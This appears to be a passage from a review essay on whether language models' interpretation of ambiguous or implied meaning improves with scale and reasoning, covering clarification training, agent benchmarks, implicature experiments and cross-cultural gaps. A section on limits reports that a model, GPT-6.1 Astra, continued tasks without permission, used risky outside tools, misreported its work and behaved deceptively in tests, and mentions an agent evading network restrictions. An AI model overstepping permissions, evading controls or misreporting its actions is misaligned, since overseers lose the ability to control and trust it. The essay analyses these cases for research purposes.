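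The opening message doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the sensible reply is a question, but models often produced a full solution instead. A wrong answer didn't end the conversation, so in principle they could guess and try again once they knew more. Even so, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once.

Models kept about 95% of their original score when all the pieces came as a list in one message, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. Laban and Hayashi think the main problem is that models fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. In a side experiment that supports this, the user repeated everything said so far at the end of the conversation, which raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. But GPT-4o had scored 90.9% when given the same list at the start. It had all the information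 in both cases, so the earlier failed attempts probably explain much of the remaining gap.

Stronger models dropped only slightly less. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters kept 62.5% of its score, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion kept 64.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest on complete instructions, kept 64.5%. The five models that scored highest on those instructions kept 62% on average, compared with 57% for the five that scored lowest. Laban and Hayashi add that weak models start with lower scores, so they have less to lose. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

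Performance fell mainly because the models became less consistent. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the conversations were artificial. Laban and Hayashi think the results understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplied everything in the end. Real users rarely give out information so gradually, but that may not matter much, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

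### Giving a question credit for what follows

One remedy is to judge a question by where it leads. Zhang and colleagues did this with short factual questions that have more than one acceptable answer, for instance because "football" means different sports to different people. Their training labels come from a small simulation:

1. The model drafts six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A second model plays several users, one for each acceptable answer, and replies to every clarifying question as each user would.
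3. A third model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
4. A clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer.
5. The model trains on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring replies, using direct preference optimisation.

With two possible answers, a direct answer can satisfy only one of the two users and scores at most 0.5, while a good question can score 1. The direct answer wins ties, which discourages pointless questions, but the scoring doesn't otherwise penalize taking up the user's time. Each reading gets one simulated user, even if only one person in a hundred has it in mind, so a model can't learn from these labels whether p is 0.7 or 0.99.

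The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for how well the models' answers matched what the users wanted. The ordinary reward model in the third row was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

| Training | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after fine-tuning on sample questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
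| Asks, with preferences from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with preferences from simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from simulated outcomes beat the ordinary reward model, which made Llama 3 slightly worse, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. These results fit the suspicion about single replies.

The larger gains over answering directly are harder to attribute to better interpretation. Llama 3 gained 12.5 points on ambiguous questions, but it also gained 11.7 points on questions with only one answer, which needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. Alternatively, the simulated users may have given hints, since GPT-4 played them and knew which answer each one wanted. The researchers threw out any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can hint at an answer without stating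 it.

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations about documents, code and maths. For each candidate reply, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average score of those simulated conversations, where a conversation's score is

task success − length penalty + a judge's rating of how engaging it was

In the Python example, the question earned a much higher reward than the code once the simulation ran two or three turns ahead. The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on such rewards and compared it with the original model, given a prompt that encouraged questions. The trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 12.5%. Its documents scored 36.8 for similarity to the target articles, compared with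 35.0. The paper reports an 18.5% improvement in task performance, but this is a relative figure, and the absolute gains are only about two to four points. The reported 46.3% gain in "interactivity" is weaker evidence, because the training had rewarded a judge's rating of much the same quality.

In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the model trained this way raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

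The labels from simulated users don't count as scale, because Zhang and colleagues designed them to teach clarification. *CollabLLM* is also targeted work, though it is a close call. Wu and colleagues built a simulated user who hides a goal because they wanted a model that uncovers what people mean. But the reward is mostly for finishing the user's task, and the model learned to ask questions because they helped. Someone who believes in scale could call that general-purpose training with a longer horizon, which any chatbot company might adopt for commercial reasons.

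### Knowing when to ask

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering, but training improved its judgement of when to ask far less than it improved the questions themselves. Their Llama 2 model asked 56% of the time, and its choices agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. It did somewhat better at recognising when it could safely answer directly, with 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice.

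Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on reading-comprehension questions that their model hadn't trained on. The original Llama asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and 10% of the clear ones. After training, it asked on 53% and 28%. The gap widened, so the model had learned something about which questions needed clarifying, but it also asked more often in general.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how often people are unclear. If half of users' questions are ambiguous, the training adds two useful clarifying questions for every needless one. If only one in ten is ambiguous, it adds more than four needless clarifying questions for every useful one.

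*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judgement in programming agents, models that read and edit files and run commands on their own. It used 500 real software problems from the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each that left out much of the detail. An agent got either the full description or the summary. Its prompt said either that it could ask if anything was unclear or, more strongly, that asking was critical to success. An ideal agent would ask questions only when it got the summary.

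| Model | Failed to ask about a summary: neutral prompt | Strong prompt | Asked about a full description: neutral prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, 480 billion | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

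Under the stronger prompt, most of the models made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, much as GPT-4o did with ambiguous pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, since both of its error rates fell. It must therefore have been able to tell the two kinds of description apart better than its behaviour under the neutral prompt suggested. Under that prompt, it sometimes didn't ask out of habit, rather than because it had failed to notice that something was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves about as many ordinary coding problems as Sonnet 4.

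Newer tests include a downside to asking. *LHAW* (2026) tests models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on long tasks, varying how large the agent believes that downside is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that the models it studied had widely different strategies for asking. HiL-Bench, a recent benchmark, penalises both needless questions and failures to ask for help.

### What the answers are worth

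Vijayvargiya and colleagues also gave agents only a summary of the problem and prompted them to ask questions before solving it. GPT-4o played the user and had the full description. Every model did significantly better than it had without questions, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with full descriptions, while Llama recovered 54%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 both recovered around 80%, though Sonnet was a much better programmer. The researchers found no direct link between a model's parameter count and how well it used the answers.

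The quality of the questions mattered more than the number. Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there, averaging four questions per problem. Qwen asked six and got about as much information. The simulated user made the task easier in one respect, because it also had the list of files that needed changing and would provide it if asked.

The agents of October 2026 are far more capable, but they still rarely ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 74 tasks to carry out in a web browser. Each request came either in its original wording or in the words of one of four simulated people, such as a retired user in no hurry or a manager with a deadline. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the simulated people, and every model lost between 28% and 45% of its original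 score. Over 3,330 runs, the nine models asked only 609 questions, fewer than one for every five runs.

When the researchers required one of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before it acted, its completion on these requests fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.421. This result seems to conflict with the programming results because the losses had different causes. Vijayvargiya's team had deliberately removed essential details from the programming tasks, whereas in the browser tasks only 17.1% of the runs that lost points did so purely because of something the user hadn't said. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said and still got part of it wrong. For example, someone who wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers got a list of options pairing pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. That may be a failure to grasp what "simple" meant,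 but many of the other failures could have been mistakes in carrying out a long task.

Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked in the main experiment concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Some of the apparent harm from requiring models to ask questions comes from the scoring. When asked a question, a simulated user who had already given the complete original request would add new conditions, and an agent that followed them could fail a check written for the original request.

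### Limits misread and limits ignored

An agent that does something it shouldn't may have misread its instructions, or it may have understood them and not complied. Only the first is an interpretive gap, so better reading wouldn't help with the second.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which is more common. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks under four harnesses (the software around a model that manages its tools and controls what it sees). Each task came in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing.

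| What the instructions leave unclear | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Both | Both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

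The agents almost never broke clearly stated limits, as they would have if they routinely ignored limits they understood. So when the limits were ambiguous, most of the violations probably came from how the agents read them. The agents may have chosen whichever reading let them get on with the job, and these figures can't rule that out. The 4.7% figure is weak evidence about interpretation, because nobody had told the agent about the limit in those runs and better reading could not have revealed it. A cautious person might still have checked before opening someone else's files.

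The last column is an estimate because no one answered the agents' questions during the experiment. Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average result on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would help most when the goal is missing and hardly at all when the limits are unclear. Agents seldom asked about limits, and unclear limits don't hinder them the way a missing goal does.

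How often an agent asked also depended more on the harness than on the model, mainly because agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. Newer or bigger models alone are therefore unlikely to determine how often agents ask.

The most prominent recent case of an agent overstepping is harder to classify. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The public details come from a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that other outlets summarised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It had also become less reliable at explaining what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra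 Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. (An agent that got around OpenAI's network restrictions that same month was a different model, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points out.)

Misreading the instruction could explain why the model carried on without permission. A request to finish a project doesn't specify which steps need approval, so a model could honestly read it as approving all of them. But a misreading doesn't explain false reports about the work afterwards. A model might lose track of its actions in a long task, but if the reports were deceptive, as OpenAI's tests apparently found, that suggests the model understood more than it let on.

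Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and that persistence is difficult to balance against staying within bounds. If training rewards finished work and gives no credit for stopping to ask, it will discourage requests for permission for the same reason that scoring single replies discourages questions. This is a guess about the cause, which OpenAI has said only that it plans to investigate.

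On balance, the reports suggest that at least part of the problem was non-compliance, but they include no transcripts or failure rates. Running the comparison in *AM-Bench* on GPT-6.1 Astra would be a useful start. If the model stays within limits when the user spells them out, most of its overstepping came from misreading instructions. If it crosses them anyway, or can identify beforehand that a step needs permission and then takes it without asking, the cause is something other than misinterpretation.

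## 2025 to 2026: whether longer reasoning improves interpretation

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can look for a second reading and compare it with the first. If it does, extra test-time compute should improve interpretation, as the any-compute claim predicts. But developers mostly train models to reason at length by giving them problems with one right answer, and that could make interpretation worse.

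### Why checkable answers might favour one reading

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a maths problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more probable. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that pragmatics has no such check, because the right reading depends on context, the speaker's goals and social expectations.

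If a developer used the method anyway, it would reward guessing over asking, as any right-or-wrong marking does. It would also penalize a model for varying its guesses. Suppose the job offer was the right reading of 70% of messages like the manager's. A model that chose that reading 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time would match the answer key in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A model that always answered "job offer" would match it in 70%, even though the first model's answers reflect the real odds.

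This may not apply to existing models. The maths problems they train on have only one correct answer, and learning to find it needn't change how a model interprets a hint. A model could also discuss both readings in its reasoning without losing reward, since the reward depends only on the final answer. The idea is therefore only a hypothesis. If it is right, models should hedge less when they think longer, and this tendency should appear at the training stage that introduces checkable rewards.

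### What thinking does to "some" and "or"

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment, which concerns the words "some" and "or". "Some boys play" is logically true even if every boy plays, but it implies that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that they all play would have said "all". In the same way, "or" usually implies "not both". These implicatures come with the word unless something blocks them, whereas the burglar's "I wore gloves" means "no" only because of the question before it.

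Theories of human understanding differ on how extra thought should affect the inference from "some" to "not all". In one theory, listeners have to work out "not all", so a model that thinks longer should reach it more often. In another, "not all" comes to mind automatically, and further thought can cancel it. Adults who object to "Some elephants are mammals" take longer than those who accept it, and fewer object under time pressure. This favours the first theory, though evidence from other experiments conflicts with it.

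Kou and colleagues kept each model's parameters fixed and varied only how much it wrote before answering. They compared no reasoning, reasoning capped at a set number of tokens, and reasoning of any length up to 8,192 tokens. The results therefore isolate the effect of test-time compute, at least for models whose reasoning can be turned off completely.

They asked their questions in two ways. In the felicity framing, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must answer whether she believes that not all teenagers do. "Yes" reflects the implied reading and "no" the literal one. In the truth framing, the model must answer whether a sentence is true or false. The literal answer is strictly correct there, so a model that became literal only in that framing would just be answering the question. The results below come from the felicity framing.

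| Model | Comparison | Change in implied reading of "some" (points) | Change for "or" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | thinking off to on | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | thinking off to on | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | low to high effort | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| GPT-5 | minimal to high effort | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | minimal to high effort | +2.5 (within noise) | −20.0 |
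| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | thinking off to on | +8.9 | +1.9 (within noise) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | thinking off to high effort | +16.7 | +7.2 (within noise) |

Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models significantly more literal about at least one of the two words, and made four less literal. The main figures for the open models come from only 26 to 33 items per word, but when the researchers repeated the test with 300 items per word, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped by 37.7 points on both words. The pattern is much less regular among the newer commercial models.

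Model size did not consistently change the effect of longer reasoning in the two families where a small and a large model with the same training recipe could be compared. High reasoning effort lowered the implied reading of "some" by 30.8 points in the smaller gpt-oss model but by only 6.4 points in the 120-billion-parameter version, a drop that could be chance. In OLMo-3, the larger model was the one that became more literal.

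The same extra thinking helped with meanings that depend on context. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, accuracy rose by 10.7 points on figures of speech and by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers. On that set and another of everyday presuppositions, none of the 14 models tested got significantly worse. This is good evidence for the any-compute claim. Thinking about why someone mentioned gloves leads a model to the implied meaning, while thinking about the word "some" often leads it back to the literal meaning.

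### A reading that comes and goes

To find out when the change happens, Kou and colleagues cut off the model's written reasoning (its trace) at various points and made it answer from there. With no reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose the implied reading of "some" in 35.8% of cases. This rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In one example, the question is whether "Some elephants are mammals" describes the facts well. The model's trace calls the sentence technically correct, questions whether it is precise enough, and then repeatedly reverses its judgment.

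In 67.4% of that model's traces on "some", cutting the trace early produced the implied reading, while the full trace produced the literal one. This figure is somewhat generous, because one implied answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough to count. Nearly all the models show a fall, though not always after an early rise. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 started high and only fell.

The method shows which answer a piece of text leads to, not the model's internal processing. The researchers had also predicted that words such as "technically" would mark the point where the answer changed. Such words preceded the change in only 20.6% of the traces where the answer changed, but appeared in 39.1% of those where it didn't. It therefore remains unclear what in the reasoning changes the answer.

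### Is the literal reading a mistake?

Both readings are legitimate for a sentence without context. An engineer who hears that "some of the tests failed" may be wise to allow for the possibility that all of them did. Kou and colleagues accept this, so they report which reading a model chose instead of marking it right or wrong.

For some of their items, the literal answer is even the more defensible one. In one, a speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the question is whether she believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The literal answer is "no", and because the researchers used only pairs on which the two readings give different answers, the answer that counts as implied must be "yes". Few listeners would answer "yes", so a model that switches to "no" after thinking has improved. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters,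 thinking lowered the implied reading of "some" by 59.7 points when both sentences were negative, and raised it by 56.2 points when only the first was negative.

A bias towards one answer could also explain part of the shift. When the researchers reworded the question so that "no" became the implied answer, thinking made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 less literal instead of more. In a format without "yes" and "no" as the choices, thinking still lowered the rate of implied readings of "some" by 34.0 points. But that format asks whether the second sentence must be true if the first is. This is a question about logic, so a literal answer is hardly a failure to understand the speaker. GPT-5 gives better evidence that bias isn't the whole explanation. Its general tendency to say "yes" rose with reasoning effort, which should have raised its rate of implied readings, but the rate fell.

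Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues provide a comparison with people on 46 uses of "some" from real telephone calls. People accepted the "not all" interpretation of all 46. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 also accepted all of them with thinking off, but only 80.4% with a budget of 512 thinking tokens, and 65.2% when Kou's team set no limit. GPT-5.4 fell from 41 items to 38. These drops do not necessarily show worse interpretation, because the same Qwen3 model accepted 97.8% of the interpretations when the prompt left out the utterance. Its perfect score may have come more from a tendency to agree than from what the speaker said.

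The second half of that test gave the opposite result. The speaker takes the implicature back, for instance by adding "I think they all do that now", and the model should become less confident in "not all". In Kou's rerun, the 8-billion Qwen3 did so for 46.4% of items without thinking and 94.2% with it. GPT-5.4 improved from 87.0% to 93.5%. A good listener has to draw the inference and also give it up when the speaker takes it back. Thinking made the models less ready to do the first but better at the second.

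Scenarios that specify whether the speaker knows all the facts are a fairer test, because the context settles the reading. "Some students passed" implies that others failed if the speaker has checked every exam paper, but not if they have checked only half the pile. A panel of annotators judged 24 scenarios of this kind. They found "some" misleading whenever a speaker who had checked everything used it for "all", and fine whenever the speaker hadn't. Most models' judgments barely differed between the two kinds of speaker. Those of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss differed by 84.0 points at low reasoning effort, but by only 62.5 at high effort. That drop is a real error, because the model made less use of information that settles the reading, though it appeared in only one model. On the other items, it is fairer to say that longer reasoning made interpretations more literal than that it made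 them worse.

### Did checkable rewards cause it?

Kou and colleagues also tested models saved at successive stages of training. The table shows how often each gave the implied reading of "some" without any thinking. Before running the main experiments, they had predicted that the habit of reading the word literally would appear with checkable rewards.

| Model | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After checkable rewards |
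|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Think, 7 billion | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion, rewards for maths only | 75.6% | skipped | skipped | 78.2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
| Tülu-3, 8 billion | not tested | 46.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The evidence doesn't fit the simple account that checkable rewards make models literal. The second row is the cleanest test, because the developers applied these rewards directly to the pretrained model, and its rate of implied readings hardly changed. In Tülu-3, the rate fell earlier, during preference tuning. In OLMo-3-Think, the largest drop came when the model learned to imitate written reasoning, but a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had also learned from reasoning traces, rose from 41.0% to 85.9%. Checkable rewards may still contribute to literal reading, since the rate fell in both OLMo-3-Think and OLMo-2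 during the stage that used them.

These figures describe a model's starting point, not the effect of thinking. When a model starts out more literal, thinking may change it less. The final stage of training made OLMo-3-Think more literal from the start, and the further effect of thinking shrank from −32.1 points to −2.6.

### Fewer answers in the middle

The other prediction, that thinking makes models hedge less, has better support. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions that assumed, to varying degrees, that about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge were true. The mildest version only asked about the claim, and the strongest demanded a supporting article with citations. A model should agree with true claims, challenge false ones and stay neutral on those with mixed evidence.

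With reasoning on, overall accuracy rose by 2% to 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, handled 73.7% of the false claims correctly, up from 68.6%. But the models also gave fewer neutral answers, and several got worse on mixed claims, where neutral was right. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 18.5% to 5.0% on those, and gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters from 25.7% to 7.9%. (Two Qwen3 models improved by about two points, from a very low start.)

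Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that training for a single correct answer encourages models to converge on a confident conclusion. Of the 240 responses they read that supported false claims, 57% contained doubts in the reasoning. Similarly, in the traces on "some", a reading appears in the reasoning but is missing from the answer. The explanation is still a guess, because the study compared models with reasoning on and off, not different kinds of training. A mixed scientific record also differs from an ambiguous sentence, so the result is only indirect evidence of whether a model would mention both of the manager's possible meanings.

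In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people and four models to rate, for example, how likely it is that Daniel has a sister, given the sentence "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister". Another model marked the written reasoning against a checklist drawn from linguistic theory. The models with the most human-like ratings often reasoned incoherently, and those that reasoned better gave less human-like ratings. This is weak evidence about compute, because the study tested only four models and did not vary how long each one reasoned. It does suggest that good explanations and human-like judgements don't always occur together, which is a problem for grading interpretation by the reasons a model gives.

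Longer reasoning can also hurt performance outside language tasks. Kou and colleagues cite earlier studies, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025), in which it lowered accuracy on easy problems, on deduction, or on tasks with distracting material. They also cite a 2026 finding that OpenAI's o3 got worse at questions about what one person thinks another believes when it put more effort into reasoning. All of these tasks have a right answer, so the models were plainly making more mistakes.

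### Getting the implied reading back

Kou and colleagues designed four remedies in advance. One put a sentence at the start of the model's thinking, and another added a check before the thinking ended. The other two trained the model on its own correct traces, one by fine-tuning and the other by preference optimisation. All four missed the targets the researchers had set.

In a preliminary version of the first, the researchers opened the trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this raised the rate of the implied reading of "some" from 0.0% to 12.8%. The rate was 2.6% with a neutral sentence of the same length and 29.5% with thinking off. The effect was much larger in the newer 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, where the rate rose from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above the model's score without thinking.

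After the failures, the researchers tried having the model answer questions about "some" and "or" from only the first 128 tokens of its reasoning trace. On new items, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 then chose the implied reading 20.5% of the time, up from 1.2%. The method applies only to these questions, so someone has to specify them beforehand. Turning thinking off for them may work at least as well, since the same model had chosen the implied reading on roughly 30% to 40% of similar items without thinking.

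Training models on reasoning has worked better. *Understand the Implication* used about 66,000 question-and-answer pairs in which the reply implies yes or no. GPT-4o-mini wrote a line of reasoning for each correct answer, and a linguist wrote 50 templates for the misunderstandings behind wrong ones. Three small models, with one to two billion parameters, learned either from answers alone or from answers with reasoning. Including the reasoning raised accuracy by 11.12 points on average. The best small model did about as well as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which had no such training. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge passing to the small models rather than from reasoning.

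*PRAGREST* avoids that problem by having a model teach itself. The model writes short scenes, each with a question and an answer, and discards the least convincing half. A special prompt then instructs it to compare what the speaker said with what she could have said. For example, if a colleague is asked about a talk and replies that the slides were nice, the model can reason that she would have said she liked the talk if she had. The model then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, with the special prompt removed. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning, in which it judges its own answers against the ones it wrote earlier.

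The table gives results for Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters on the tests by Hu, Ruis, Yu and their colleagues. The third row shows results for Park's adaptation of the method from *Understand the Implication*.

| Extra training | Multiple-choice questions (Hu) | Yes-or-no replies (Ruis) | Written explanations (Yu), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 82.7% | 7.78 |
| Preference tuning on social situations | 77.5% | 83.5% | 7.71 |
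| GPT-4o-mini's reasoning | 81.1% | 83.2% | 7.53 |
| Self-teaching with a general prompt | 84.6% | 84.3% | 8.07 |
| PragReST | 85.8% | 86.5% | 8.14 |

On the yes-or-no test, PragReST reached the human average of 86.2%. Park and colleagues attribute the gain to comparing what was said with unspoken alternatives, but the difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. Most of the gain came simply from practising on hints. The two older methods did little for a model that could already reason.

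Kou and colleagues independently tested the 8-billion-parameter PragReST model. With thinking on, it chose the implied reading of "some" in 19.2% of cases and of "or" in 21.2%, compared with 0.0% and 1.0% for the ordinary model. This reversed more than half of the shift towards literal readings, while the score on indirect answers fell by only 1.4 points. The result is further evidence against the kind of reward being the cause of that shift. PragReST includes reinforcement learning towards a single reference answer, much as maths training does, but its models practised on a different subject and became less literal.

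These gains don't count as gains from scale alone, because somebody chose the data or the prompts to improve interpretation. The gains on figures of speech and indirect answers do count, because the researchers only let the model reason for longer. Neither kind of result shows a model keeping two readings open. Nearly all the tests require the model to choose one reading, and none has it predict how a hundred people would divide between readings. PragReST's filter is meant to discard ambiguous scenes before training, so a model could learn everything in the training data without ever practising on a message like the manager's.

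## 2025 to 2026: reading across cultures and reading literature

Researchers get one right answer per item partly by choosing sentences that their annotators agree on, and annotators with a shared background agree more easily. Someone from a village where families leave a door open for the dead would understand the fisherman's wife differently from someone who doesn't know the custom. A trained critic would also find meaning in her repeating the line every night. If scale improves this kind of reading too, larger models should show smaller gaps between cultures and read more like critics.

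### How a gap can widen while everything improves

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, proposed a way to measure such gaps. They assume that a model's error on a group of texts falls as a power of the training compute, F:

E(F) = αF^(−β)

Here α sets how high the error starts and β sets how fast it falls. They then divide the error on the group they are interested in by the error on a baseline group that current models handle well. The ratio is

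G(F) = γF^Δβ

where γ is the ratio of the two α values and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the other group's. If Δβ is positive, the baseline improves faster and the gap widens. If it is negative, the gap closes, however large it was to begin with.

Suppose a small model has an error of 1.00 on American texts and 1.10 on Nigerian ones, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the American error by 20% and the Nigerian error by 15%. After two such increases, the errors fall to 0.64 and 0.79, but the Nigerian error is now 24% higher than the American one, up from 10%. The ratio can also exaggerate the problem. After ten increases, the Nigerian error would be twice the American one, but the difference between them would be only 0.11, about the same as at the start.

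Held and colleagues trained 255 models with between 10^18 and 10^20 operations each, using three collections of text. The models had no post-training, so the results bear on the pretraining claim.

The gaps between academic subjects narrowed with scale. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the smallest models trained on a collection rich in academic and legal writing did 29% worse on the humanities than on science and maths. At 10^20 operations, the gap was under 5%. For models trained on two collections of mostly web text, it shrank from 21% to 12% and from 21% to 4%. These results support the case for scale, but the humanities questions cover subjects such as law and philosophy and all have an answer key, so they test knowledge more than interpretation.

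The results for regional English were mixed. Held and colleagues measured how well models predicted text from the written part of the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country, all sampled in the same way.

| Variety | Change in the gap with US English per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 points |
| Singapore | hardly changes |
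| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

Prediction improved for every variety of English. But in one collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, and by 10^20 operations the gap with US English was about 5% for Nigerian English and 2% for Singaporean English.

Across ten varieties, the trend was better for countries with more English speakers online (a correlation of at least 0.82), which suggests that the models had seen too little text from the others. But when the researchers gave a model with 40 million parameters more of the same mixture of training text, it improved on all the varieties together and the gaps stayed the same. The gaps changed when they increased the number of parameters. They leave it to later work to test whether extra text from Sri Lanka or Nigeria would reverse the trend.

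The method may be flawed because its formula has no term for the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, a term that Hoffmann and colleagues included in theirs. Suppose this minimum loss is 0.60 for American texts and 0.66 for Nigerian ones, perhaps because the Nigerian texts contain more unfamiliar names, and that a model has an avoidable loss of 0.60 on both. Its total loss is then 5% higher on the Nigerian texts. If training cuts the avoidable loss to 0.15 on both, the gap grows to 8%, even though the model learned both varieties equally well. This is unlikely to explain everything, given the link with the number of people online, since there is no obvious reason for small online populations to write less predictable prose.

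The models were also tiny. GPT-3 used roughly 3,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Held and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows much about how differences in raw prediction affect a model's users. A model that predicts Nigerian prose slightly worse may still understand a Nigerian speaker's hint.

### Fluent Danish and Danish opinions

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. From the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, they took the share of people in each country who favour positions on subjects such as family, work, religion and the environment. They asked models, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people on each topic and to write the replies. The prompt never named a country, because users seldom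 do. GPT-3.5 labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the model's ranking of the topics by support with the real population's ranking.

They tested two series of models, all released by 2024. In Google's Gemma series, which ran from 2 to 27 billion parameters, models with better language skills agreed more closely with the population in all four languages. In OpenAI's series, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, this was true only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models agreed less. The best scores were only about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match.

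The Gemma result supports the case for scale, since size was the main difference between the models. But it rests on three models, and Google trained the two smaller ones to imitate a stronger model and the largest in the ordinary way. OpenAI changed both size and post-training between releases. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that better language skills may help up to a point, after which other factors matter more.

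A model's consistency predicted its cultural agreement better than its language skills did. The models often changed their stance when the researchers reworded the question, much more than the survey results changed when they resampled the respondents. This noise limits agreement, so if a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.36, their expected correlation with anything else is at most 0.6, the square root of 0.36. Some of the apparent gain in cultural agreement may therefore come from steadier answers.

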